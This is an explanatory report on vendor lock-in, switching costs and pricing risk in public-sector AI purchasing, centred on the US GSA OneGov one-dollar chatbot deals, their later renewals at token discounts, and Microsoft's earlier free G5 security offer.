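# Vendor lock-in and pricing risk in AI products bought by public institutions

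## What vendor lock-in means when the product is an AI service

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost a buyer more than accepting a worse price or service. The problem is much older than AI products. Economists developed most of the theory by studying computers, software and telephone service, and in the 1970s American officials were already arguing over what it cost an agency to replace one maker's mainframe with another's. The problem has returned because public bodies now rely on chatbots, writing assistants and data platforms from a few private suppliers, who can raise the price, withdraw the product or lose the right to sell it.

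British government contracts for AI reached £573 million by August 2025, already more than in the whole of 2024, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI between 2022 and 2024. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, spoke to more than fifty officials and experts and found that public bodies mostly buy ready-made licences, often through a cloud or office-software platform they already use. Some AI arrives without any purchase, through a free pilot or as a new feature in an existing tool. An office can therefore come to depend on a supplier before anyone there has compared it with others.

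### The layers of an AI product

An AI assistant looks like a single product to its users, but it has at least four layers, which may belong to different firms. The model is the trained program that produces the answers. A hosting cloud supplies the rented computers on which the model runs. The interface is the chat window or app, with its log-ins and settings. The connected data and workflows are the records that the assistant searches and the office routines that staff have built around it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divide the whole industry into finer categories, with separate ones for firms that supply data and for intermediaries that adapt or monitor models, and point out that one company may belong to several categories at once.

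A benefits office might buy a chatbot from a software firm to help its thousand caseworkers answer questions about housing support. The firm lets customers choose among models from four developers. If one developer doubles its price, the office can pick another model from a menu and spend a week checking the answers, so it is not locked in to any one developer. But after three years, its conversations are stored in the software firm's own format, the rules that pass urgent cases to a supervisor exist only in the firm's editing tool, and the caseworkers know no other interface. If the software firm doubles its price, the office will find it much harder to switch.

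A neighbouring office might have the opposite problem. It wrote its own chat window and keeps its own records, but it tuned every instruction to the quirks of one model, so the model would be much harder to replace than the window. Hopkins and colleagues note that an application built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to move to another. Klotz (2026) makes a similar point in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* about organisations that use AI coding tools to write their own software instead of buying it. They own the code but still depend on somebody else's AI.

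### How suppliers charge, and how open the models are

Suppliers measure the use of language models in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. Customers pay for the tokens they use under consumption-based pricing, and a fixed charge per user under seat-based pricing, however much each person uses the service.

Whether an office pays by the token or by the seat can make a large difference to its budget. Suppose a supplier charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A caseworker asks twenty questions a day, each with 3,000 tokens in and 500 out. That comes to about a cent a question, or $48 over a year of 220 working days. If the office then connects the assistant to claimants' files, adding 30,000 tokens of case notes to each question, the same questions cost $312 a year, even though the price per token has not changed. Under a seat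 price, the supplier would have borne that increase, at least until renewal. But an office full of people who rarely open the assistant would do better paying by the token.

Models also differ in who may run them. A proprietary model is available only through its developer or the developer's licensed hosts. Others can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) under a licence. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source, though people often call them that. Anyone may read, run, change and pass on the code of open-source software, whereas an open-weight model's licence may forbid some uses, and its developer may keep the training data private.

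The attraction for a buyer is that nobody can switch off a copy of the model already on the buyer's own machines. The office can run the model itself, on computers it owns or rents and controls (self-hosting), or hire one of several hosts to run it. This reduces lock-in at the model and cloud layers, but not the lock-in from conversations stored in a proprietary format. Whether it also saves money depends heavily on how much the office uses the machines.

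### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier: money, staff time, data, retraining and disruption. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) trace it to an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again for a new one. When the benefits office tidies its claims database, or teaches caseworkers to check a chatbot's answers against the rules, that work does not lock it in, because the work keeps its value under any supplier.

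The technical costs of switching AI services lie in prompts (the standing written instructions that shape a model's answers), integrations that connect the service to other software, and fine-tuned models, which are trained further on the buyer's own examples. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives much the same list. Prompts are plain text and easy to copy, but each one needs retesting because a new model may respond differently to the same words. Fine-tuned models are harder to move because they often stay on the supplier's servers, so an office that leaves keeps its examples but has to pay for the training again.

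Some of this lock-in is a choice. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) notes that a buyer can redesign what it buys to be less specific to one supplier, at some sacrifice in performance. The benefits office could write plainer prompts that work tolerably on several models and accept slightly worse answers today.

The cost of moving data to another AI service comes from file formats and stored histories. An office may have a right to its old conversations but receive them in a file that no other product can open. Many assistants also search documents using an index of numerical codes that one model computed. A different model generally cannot use those codes, so an office that switches models must rebuild the index.

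The organisational costs are training, habits and security approval, and they are easy to underestimate because they do not appear on the supplier's invoice. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* cites a study of large business-management systems in which the total cost of installation was eleven times greater than the purchase price of the software, because of infrastructure upgrades, consultants and retraining. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a buyer who has used both products need not pay again, from transactional costs, which recur with every move. Caseworkers who remember the old system need little retraining to return to it, but moving the records back costs as much as moving them out did.

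Contractual costs include minimum terms, long notice periods, exit fees and the loss of a loyalty discount. Unlike the other costs of switching, they only transfer money from buyer to seller and use up no real resources. The two sides can therefore remove them by agreeing on better exit terms, though staff would still have to learn a new system. Exit terms are the clauses on data return, notice, transition help and price when the buyer leaves.

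An office that renews a contract may be locked in, or it may think the product is the best one and would stay even if switching were free, so renewal alone does not prove lock-in. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, tried to distinguish the two using US federal purchases of mainframe computers. He found that agencies tended to buy again from the supplier they had, and that their choice of vendor was influenced by whether the new system was compatible with the machines they already owned. Farrell and Klemperer add that the incumbent's advantage remained after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why a particular agency and vendor might suit each other. Satisfaction with the product would not explain the effect of incompatibility. However, these agencies were buying hardware half a century ago, and the effect should not be assumed to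 be the same size for chatbots.

Vendor lock-in also differs from dependence on a whole market. If every supplier doubles its price, or if all of them rent computers from the same cloud company and that company fails, the benefits office gains nothing by switching, even if switching is free. Portable data and short contracts are remedies for lock-in, but the office needs something outside the market to protect it from market-wide dependence, such as a self-hosted model or staff who can still do the work by hand.

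Lock-in can harm a customer even if the price doesn't rise. In a theoretical model by Burnat and Davidson, a customer who cannot credibly leave has less reason to watch for faults, because finding one brings little redress. The supplier anticipates this and spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching costs are high and 0.27 when they are low, with nothing else changed. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Burnat and Davidson offer no data on how strong the effect is in practice.

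### Hold-up, and the cheap first year

A public body may have a dozen bidders before it signs a contract. By the time of renewal, in Williamson's account, the two sides have made investments that they cannot put to another use, and very few parties remain in the relationship. This creates a danger that economists call hold-up, in which one side uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms. A perfect contract would prevent it, but complex contracts always have gaps because people cannot foresee everything. Williamson assumes that most people do what they say most of the time, but he is concerned about large, unplanned disturbances that the contract does not cover, when a lot of money is at stake.

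A supplier that expects to have this power later will cut its opening price to win the customer, and the core model in Farrell and Klemperer shows by how much. Two identical suppliers compete for one buyer over two periods, and neither can promise its future price. Supplying the product costs *c₁* in the first period and *c₂* in the second, and changing supplier costs the buyer *s*. In the second period the rival will go as low as *c₂*, so the incumbent charges just under *c₂ + s* and keeps the customer. Both suppliers expect this extra profit of *s*, so they undercut each other for the first sale until the opening price falls to *c₁ − s*. Over both periods the buyer pays *c₁ + c₂*, the same as it would with no switching cost. This holds even if the buyer ignores the second period, because competition for the first sale already produces the discount.

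Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, a set of notes to their business book *Information Rules*, tell the same story about internet providers, with no final period. Each provider offers newcomers a first-month discount equal to the switching cost. It then charges a regular price of

*p = c + s · r / (1 + r)*

where *c* is the monthly cost of service and *r* the monthly interest rate. The provider has in effect invested *s* in a customer and collects a small return on it every month after that.

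This pattern is called "invest, then harvest". Burnat and Davidson attribute it to Farrell and Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988), though that paper's own result differs somewhat. In its model, new buyers keep arriving while old ones are tied to their supplier, and the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on them and leaves the new buyers to its rival. The supplier making the generous offer will therefore often be the one with few existing customers.

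A familiar example is the cheap printer that needs expensive ink cartridges. Varian quotes an estimate that Hewlett-Packard's printer-supplies division made about $500 million in operating profit on $2.4 billion of sales, while the rest of the company lost $100 million on $9.2 billion. He doesn't think this pricing obviously harms customers, since someone who prints very little benefits from a cheap printer.

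The theory is less reassuring under looser assumptions. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs seem more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and that a bargain followed by a high price distorts how much people buy. Varian reports Klemperer's general view that switching costs are bad for consumers because they raise prices over a product's life and discourage new suppliers. Rhodes (2013) is more balanced, with a model in which switching costs can raise or lower long-run prices and are more likely to raise them in the short run. The reassuring result depends on real competition for the first sale. A buyer who takes the first contract without comparing offers may pay the higher price later without having received the initial discount.

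### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office pays per user and its contract is up for renewal. A rival charges $240 per user a year, and switching would cost a one-time $150 per user. Over a three-year contract, the rival would cost 3 × $240 + $150 = $870 per user, or $290 a year. The incumbent can therefore charge up to $290 per user a year before the office would save money by leaving.

The premium is $50 a year, or $150 over the contract, which equals the switching cost. A five-year contract would spread that cost over more years and lower the ceiling to $270 a year. At $290 the office is right to stay, though the price may be irritating. Williamson proposes comparing any arrangement with alternatives that someone could actually put in place, including the cost of doing so, and by that test the rival is no cheaper.

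Suppose the incumbent had won the office by charging $1 per user for the first year, like the one-dollar deals that AI companies offered US agencies in 2025. Setup costs are about the same with either supplier, so they don't affect the comparison.

| Price per user | Year 1 | Each later year | Total over 4 years | Total over 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price from the start | $240 | $240 | $960 | $1,680 |
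| $90 first year, then the $290 ceiling | $90 | $290 | $960 | $1,830 |
| $1 first year, then the $290 ceiling | $1 | $290 | $871 | $1,741 |
| $1 first year, but leaving now costs $600 | $1 | $440 | $1,321 | $2,641 |

Over four years, the nearly free offer leaves the office $89 per user better off, even though the office pays the full premium at renewal, so a discount is not necessarily a bad deal. The office would break even at an opening price of $90, which is the rival's $240 minus the $150 switching cost. The two-period model predicts the same price if the service costs $240 to supply.

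If moving still costs $150 at the second renewal, the incumbent can charge $290 for another three years, leaving the office $61 per user behind after seven years. Rivals may prevent this by paying customers to switch. If they all offer new customers a $150 discount, as in the notes by Shapiro and Varian, then at 5% interest the regular price settles at about $247 and the yearly premium is $7 instead of $50. An office negotiating a renewal would benefit from finding out whether any rival will pay for the move.

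The last row is the dangerous case. Williamson observes that some investments become specific to one supplier only while a contract is running, as people learn by doing. Suppose the staff who could run the old system have retired and every letter template now passes through the assistant. Leaving costs $600 per user, and the ceiling goes to $440. The original offer was fair, but leaving became more expensive after the office signed. An office that assumed a $150 switching cost at signing would have miscalculated badly.

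A buyer may foresee all of this and still be unable to pay. For a thousand users, the bill rises from $1,000 in the first year to $290,000 in the second. If the $239,000 saving has gone back to the treasury or been spent on something else, the buyer can't use it to pay the second bill.

### Why public bodies are a special case

Public bodies commonly receive their budgets a year at a time and may have to return what they do not spend. Unlike a private firm, they may therefore be unable to save money from a cheaper year to cover a more expensive one, so a contract that is good value over four years can still cause a budget crisis in the second. They also run services that they are not allowed to stop. A company can suspend a product for a month while it changes systems, but a benefits office has to keep paying claimants, so it must run the old and new services side by side. Suppliers know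 that this raises the cost of switching.

Competition rules require agencies to invite rival bids for most large purchases. This is the best protection in the theory above, but a competition takes months and is part of the cost of leaving a vendor. The rules usually allow exceptions, including sole-source awards, which give the contract to one supplier without competition. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, studied when US agencies used sole-source awards to buy mainframes. The extent of competition among vendors and the value of the purchase both influenced the decision, and long experience with the incumbent seems to have influenced it too.

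Public buyers must decide whether to count their own switching costs when they compare bids. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) looks at the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, which was widely believed to ignore these costs in the 1970s. Agencies complained, but a House committee defended the practice because it feared that counting the costs in full would leave only vendors whose machines were compatible with the old ones. After auditors issued a critical report in 1980, the GSA settled on estimating conversion costs before each purchase and adding them to the bids of incompatible vendors.

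Cabral and Greenstein think the old policy was more sensible than its critics allowed. If the benefits office must take the lowest bid and may not count the $150 switching cost, an incumbent asking $290 loses, so it has to bid under $240 to keep the contract. But the rival sometimes wins, and the office then pays to move when staying would have been cheaper. In their model, ignoring switching costs works better when most offices are already with the lowest-cost supplier, and counting them works better when most are with a more expensive one. In between, it can be best to count part of them, about a fifth in one numerical example.

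The policy works only if the buyer cannot change its mind once the bids are in, so it helped that the central agency picked the winner, rather than the office that would have to switch. The policy was also bound to be unpopular, because lower bids benefit many offices a little, while an office that has to convert its programs may pay for the work out of its own budget. Those offices would have complained even if the policy was saving the government money.

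## The US government's one-dollar AI deals and their renewal

The $1 first year in that example is based on a real offer. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme under which it negotiates one price for a software product on behalf of the whole federal government. On 6 August GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, for $1 for a year, with 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Six days later Anthropic offered its chatbot, Claude, at the same price. Google then undercut both with Gemini for Government, a bundle of AI tools that GSA priced at $0.47 per agency through 2026.

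Prices kept falling. In September 2025 xAI offered its Grok models for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far, and the AI search company Perplexity later charged $0.25. Microsoft made Copilot, the assistant in its office software, free for up to a year to agencies on its G5 government licence, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*.

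### What an agency got for a dollar

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's one-dollar price covered an agency or a single user. GSA (2025) announced the deal as "$1 Per Agency". Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, listed the price "per organization" in its purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*. But by August 2026 GSA's public list of offers, *OneGov IT*, had Claude at "$1 per User", and the trade news site FedScoop repeated the per-user figure.

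The per-agency price is almost certainly right for the original deal, because both the announcement and the reseller's sales terms list it. The later per-user label is probably a mistake, though GSA may have changed the terms. A department of 50,000 people would have owed $1 under the per-agency price or $50,000 under the per-user price, compared with $9 million a year at OpenAI's normal licence fee of $15 per person a month.

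Carahsoft promised access to "frontier models" in its guide but limited the one-dollar Claude offer to Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, excluding the more capable Opus. An agency could therefore spend the promotional year getting used to Claude and still have to pay for Opus.

According to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. GSA later put the number at roughly 3.5 million. These figures count employees who could use a tool, and many may never have opened it. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users, but that total includes state and local governments. Anthropic reported in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year, but it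 did not give the starting level.

### A competitor's protest

Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI products to organisations, almost immediately challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. It filed protests on 15 August 2025 with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that the company soon filed another against the Google deal.

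The company's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, explained the grounds for its protest in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). He argued that federal rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, and that no commercial customer gets ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar. He also said that the products lacked the necessary security approvals, and that the dollar covered the user interface but agencies would owe regular fees for the secure models. The deals lasted a year, he added, with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five".

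Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome because it was trying to sell AI services to the same agencies at ordinary prices. Its security complaint was weak for Claude for Government, which GSA had described as supporting work at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal security approval scheme for cloud services. The complaint was stronger for ChatGPT Enterprise, which received approval at the "Low" level only in early 2026. Ask Sage's complaint about later years was correct. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, OpenAI's head of government sales said the company could give agencies quotes but would not give the reporter an estimate because the market was competitive.

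GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on 18 December 2025 without considering any of this. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA created the $1 offer by changing the price list in its existing contract with Carahsoft, which sells the products of more than 300 companies. GAO generally does not review changes to contracts after their award. It makes an exception when a change exceeds the contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can invoke it. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft under the same contract, so it had no standing. GAO used nearly identical reasoning in the Anthropic decision.

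In a statement to Washington Technology, Chaillan called the result a failure of accountability and predicted that the deals would waste billions (*GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, 2025). The dismissal shows that a company in Ask Sage's position cannot get a ruling on lock-in from GAO when the discount is made by amending someone else's contract. It leaves open whether the deals were lawful or good value.

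### Tillipman's argument

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, criticized the OneGov prices in a March 2026 paper. Tillipman compared them to loss leaders, the products that a shop sells below cost to bring customers in.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook, has a rule against buying-in. Its *3.501-1 Definition* defines buying-in as submitting an offer below anticipated costs while expecting either to increase the contract amount after award or to win follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices" that recover the loss. According to the accompanying text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Buying-in*, the practice may reduce competition or lead to poor performance, and contracting officers must act to prevent the contractor from recovering its losses.

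A dollar a year for a large department is plainly below cost. It is harder to show that the supplier expects to recover the loss in the way the rule describes. A supplier might accept the loss as advertising, or hope to make money from agencies that later use much more of the product at an ordinary price. The definition does not clearly cover the second plan, because an ordinary price is not an artificially high one. Tillipman uses the rule as a framework for the risk, which seems better than using it to accuse suppliers. The rule's wording may also be changing, because in September 2025 the council that maintains the FAR published replacement text for the part that contains it (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025).

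Tillipman compared the promotional offers with resellers' published prices and found that the gap can be substantial. Suppliers had disclosed few renewal terms. FedScoop found that, according to Carahsoft's page for Gemini, customers "must renew at a per user price" when the promotion ended. Carahsoft's page for OpenAI described price tiers based on the number of users, and its page for Anthropic gave only an expiry date. Switching from a price per agency to a price per user can increase the total enormously, even if the price per user is modest. At OpenAI's normal price of $15 per user a month, licences for a 10,000-person agency would go from $1 to $1.8 million a year.

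The agency would pay because its staff are used to the tool. Lock-in comes from staff building routines around a tool while the agency loses the people who know how to work without it, though Tillipman concedes that the deals may not create the traditional technical lock-in to a single product. At a webinar in August 2026, Tillipman said that most people stay with what they have because it is "such a pain to migrate", and that losing the projects stored in a personal Claude account would make her weep. Staff may also keep using a tool after the agency takes it away. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned.

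All this weakens the agency's position in the next negotiation, because switching costs have grown during the contract. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote, so the time to secure exit rights is before staff start using the product. The paper recommends binding prices for after a promotion ends, limits on pilots, records of how dependent each agency has become, and public disclosure of the full terms for every OneGov supplier.

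Mike Horton, formerly the acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, described the same danger to FedScoop, imagining a price that goes from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute" once agencies have built their workflows around the product. He also pointed out that agencies, not the AI companies, pay for the integration work. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency paying full price for the licence would face the same integration bill. That is true if the agency would have bought the product anyway, but if it started because of the dollar price, the integration bill is part of the cost of accepting the offer.

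Nina-Simone Edwards of Georgetown Law also raised the concern, in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (2025), that the government would come to depend on a couple of companies for sensitive work, and that a breach at either could expose its data. A fair renewal price would not remove that concern.

### GSA's case for the deals

GSA does not accept that OneGov causes lock-in. Laura Stanton, then acting commissioner of the GSA service that runs federal purchasing, said agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Another GSA official told FedScoop that the agency had deliberately made the offers temporary, and would look at demand, performance and the market before deciding what to do when they expired. This is a serious argument, because in 2025 no agency could know how useful a chatbot would be to its staff, and a year of real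 use for a dollar was a cheap way to find out.

GSA also argues that the government bargains better as one buyer. According to Stanton, separate purchases leave agencies with different terms for the same product and weaken the government's leverage. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the agency that runs Medicare, made the point by asking whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies negotiating for similar services. Pooling addresses part of Tillipman's concern, since an office that has become dependent on ChatGPT does not have to renegotiate alone. But GSA cannot easily threaten to leave on behalf of 3.5 million people, so the size that helps it get a discount may also make that threat less credible.

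The last argument that the deals don't create lock-in is that suppliers still compete. GSA states in its list of common questions that OneGov neither limits competition nor creates lock-in, because agencies choose their own products and must still get quotes before they order. The availability of several nearly free rivals supports this claim more than the quote requirement does. An agency that ran ChatGPT and Gemini side by side for a year would have staff who know both, and would find either one easier to drop. An agency that gave everyone a single tool would benefit little from the availability of the others.

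Some evidence suggests that big departments can switch vendors when they want to. The Department of Transportation chose Google's office software under an $89 million contract, which Google and Carahsoft executives attribute to OneGov savings. GSA said the first users moved in about 22 days, with 50,000 more to follow. Moving the first group is the easy part, though, and the contract commits the department for five years.

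### The renewals

The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to expire on 30 September 2026. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that the price was unlikely to remain $1. He expected suppliers to work out what each agency's use during the promotion had cost them and propose a transparent price on that basis.

OpenAI renewed first. On 10 September 2026 GSA announced an agreement running from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, with a 50% discount on tokens and no minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported the change to charging by consumption. OpenAI also waived its $15 monthly licence fee and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, OpenAI, 2026).

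Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October it agreed to a 40% discount on tokens, with no minimum and open to state and local governments, even though it was still in a legal battle with the Pentagon. Google has kept its price at $0.47, extending the offer first to mid-November and then to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

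The table gives the position on 25 November 2026, the date of the latest update to GSA's *Buy SI*, its page of AI prices.

| Supplier | First price per agency | Current price | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 | March 2027 |

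Barbaccia was right that agencies would be charged by use. The pricing is harder to call transparent, because an agency cannot tell from a percentage discount off the list price what the service costs to run.

The renewals also count against the more alarming predictions. City governments that could not get the $1 offer in 2025 receive the same terms as the departments that did. If OpenAI were exploiting dependent agencies, one would expect those agencies to pay more than customers who had never signed up. Agencies unhappy with the price of ChatGPT can also still order Gemini for $0.47, at least until the end of February.

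Tillipman's claim that the real costs come later may still be right. Agencies that paid a dollar for a year of ChatGPT now pay for everything they use. The discounts also end around the turn of 2029, when staff will have used the tools for more than three years. Several suppliers were still giving their products away during the 2026 renewals, and they may not be doing so next time.

### Why a discount is not a price cap

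The agreements fix the percentage discount, so an agency pays more when the list price rises. With a 50% discount, if OpenAI lists a million tokens at $2, an agency pays $1. If OpenAI then raises the list price to $4, the agency still gets 50% off but pays $2, the original list price. With a 40% discount, a two-thirds increase in the list price is enough to bring the agency's price up to the original list price.

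GSA described the OpenAI agreement as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but neither GSA nor OpenAI mentioned a limit on list prices when announcing the deal, and Anthropic did not mention one either. The contracts may contain an unpublicised limit, but outsiders cannot check because GSA shows the detailed terms of each offer only to government users who log in. The $1 offers took effect through a change to the price list in Carahsoft's contract with GSA. If list prices must go through the same process, GSA may be able to object to an increase. The announcements do not show that the discount applies to that price list.

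Market pressure provides some protection because the list price also applies to private customers, so a supplier that raises it to exploit government offices risks losing business elsewhere. This protection is weaker if large companies negotiate their own prices and few customers pay the list price. If list prices fall, an agency with a percentage discount does better than one that fixed its price in dollars. The best arrangement for the buyer would be a percentage discount with a ceiling in dollars, but the public terms include no ceiling.

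Even with a cap on the price per token, an office could pay more for the same work. Suppliers regularly replace their models, and a new model may use more tokens on the same question because it reasons longer before answering. This would raise the office's bill even if published prices stayed the same.

### What the $1.4 billion is measured against

The government's claimed savings from OneGov passed $1.6 billion in August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). The next month GSA put the total at about $1.68 billion and attributed $1.4 billion of it to AI agreements. GSA did not say what baseline it used, and the choice of baseline determines most of the total.

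The baseline for the $1.4 billion in savings is probably the list price. It cannot be the agencies' previous spending, since few of them were paying anything like that much for chatbots before August 2025. Divided among 3.5 million employees, the savings come to $400 each, a little more than two years of OpenAI's current $15 monthly licence fee. GSA may have multiplied the list price of one or more products by the number of people who could use them. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* uses the same kind of comparison to advertise savings of "up to 99%" on unlimited seats.

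How much an agency saves depends on what it would have bought at full price. Licences for the benefits office's thousand caseworkers would cost $180,000 a year at the list price of $15 a month each, and the office has saved almost all of that if it would have bought them all. If it would have bought licences for only the 300 people who needed them, it has saved $54,000. If it would have bought none, it has saved nothing, although it has received a useful tool. As Murphy rightly told FedScoop, a deal is good only if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay.

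GSA's savings forecasts also deserve some caution. GSA estimated that the September 2025 Microsoft agreement could save $3.1 billion in its first year, but about a year later its total for all OneGov suppliers combined was roughly half that. The savings depend on purchases that agencies had not yet made, so the forecast may have assumed that far more agencies would sign up.

Anthropic estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If the discounts are 40% off list prices, this estimate implies that Anthropic expects the government to spend $1.5 billion on tokens with a list price of $2.5 billion. That spending may be worthwhile, but a treasury official should probably give it more attention than the $1 billion in savings.

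### Budgeting when the bill depends on use

Consumption-based pricing suits a government with 3.5 million potential users, many of them inactive, because an agency can let everyone try a tool without committing to a large contract. But it shifts the risk of rising use from the supplier to the agency. In the private sector, Forrester analysts have warned that a small group of power users can drive "a disproportionate share of costs", and Gartner complains that suppliers do not clearly explain how they calculate token use, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

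At the earlier list prices ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), an ordinary caseworker's use of the assistant in the benefits office costs about $48 a year. Suppose that 50 of the thousand caseworkers use it as an agent, a program that works through many steps on its own. It reads whole case files, checks them against the rules and drafts decisions, rereading much of the material at each step. If each of these caseworkers uses 10 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a day, the cost per person is $25 a day, or $5,500 over 220 working days.

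| Situation | Ordinary users | Heavy users | Bill after 50% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heavy users | $46,000 | $275,000 | $160,000 |
| 100 heavy users | $44,000 | $550,000 | $297,000 |
| 100 heavy users, list price up 25% | $54,000 | $688,000 | $371,000 |

The columns for ordinary and heavy users use list prices. In the first row, 5% of the staff account for 86% of the cost. When another 50 people start using agents, the bill rises by 85%, even though the office has no new staff and OpenAI has not changed its prices. A seat price of $240 per user, like the rival's in the earlier example, would cost $240,000 in every row. Paying by token is cheaper than that in the first row and more expensive in the other two, and the office cannot know in advance which row it will be in.

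Last year's average is a poor guide because it depends on a handful of people. If the office budgets for the typical caseworker and multiplies by a thousand, it will set aside about $24,000 after the discount and run out of money in the second month. Use during the $1 year is not a reliable guide either, since the Claude offer excluded the most capable models and staff had no reason to limit their questions.

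Federal agencies prepare their budget requests more than a year ahead, and the law forbids them to spend more than Congress has appropriated. A private company can decide in June to spend more on a successful tool, but an agency may have to take the money from another programme or ration the tool until October, when the new financial year begins.

OpenAI offers agencies usage estimates and spending controls, and GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly because costs "can grow quickly". A limit for each user would flag the 50 heavy users early, but it might also restrict productive work. Someone who runs an agent over hundreds of case files may be wasting tokens or may be doing the work of three people. The invoice lists only the tokens, so a manager has to find out which it is before deciding whom to cut off.

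## What followed earlier free offers: Microsoft, Google and campus ChatGPT

The full cost of the one-dollar deals will not be clear until the discounts that replaced them end in 2028 and 2029. Some earlier offers have already led to costs for public institutions. Microsoft gave US agencies free security software in 2021. That year, Google announced that it would stop giving schools and universities unlimited free storage. California State University has renewed the discounted ChatGPT contract it first signed in 2025.

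A bigger bill after a free offer does not prove lock-in, because the supplier's costs may have risen or the product may have improved. The cleanest test would compare two customers buying the same product at the same time, one who could easily leave and one who could not. If the customer who could leave pays less, lock-in is the likely reason. If both pay the same, costs or features probably matter more, unless so many customers are locked in that the supplier can raise the price for everyone.

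### Microsoft's free security upgrade

In late 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from US agencies. Members of Congress then complained that Microsoft included its advanced security tools only in G5, its most expensive government licence, while many federal employees had the cheaper G3. At a White House summit in August 2021, chief executive Satya Nadella pledged $150 million in technical services, which Microsoft said it would provide immediately.

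ProPublica investigated the offer in 2024 and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it, most of them anonymously. Microsoft offered agencies the G5 security tools free for up to a year, with consultants to install them and train staff. The White House had wanted Microsoft to add the tools permanently to agencies' existing licences, but an executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider this.

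When the free year ended, an agency had to pay for G5 or give up the tools. ProPublica reported that G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than G3's. Microsoft's price list (2026) shows a similar gap between the commercial versions, which cost $36 and $57 per user a month until July 2026. At those prices, the difference for the benefits office's thousand caseworkers would be $252,000 a year.

Former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for G5 after the 2022 and 2023 renewals. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for a competitor, said many civilian agencies also upgraded.

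Agencies stayed on G5 partly because they had removed security products from other companies. Microsoft's salespeople had advised them to do so, since G5 made those products redundant. Sondhi said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more. An agency that wanted to return to G3 would have had to buy its old products again, reinstall them and retrain its staff. The switching cost grew during the free year, as in the worst case of the worked example above.

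The free installation mattered as much as the free software. Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered agencies a free year of a single tool, Advanced Audit, and few took it up. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, called that a "lesson learned". The consultants solved this problem by doing the installation work that usually discourages new customers, and former salespeople said they expected few agencies to undo it.

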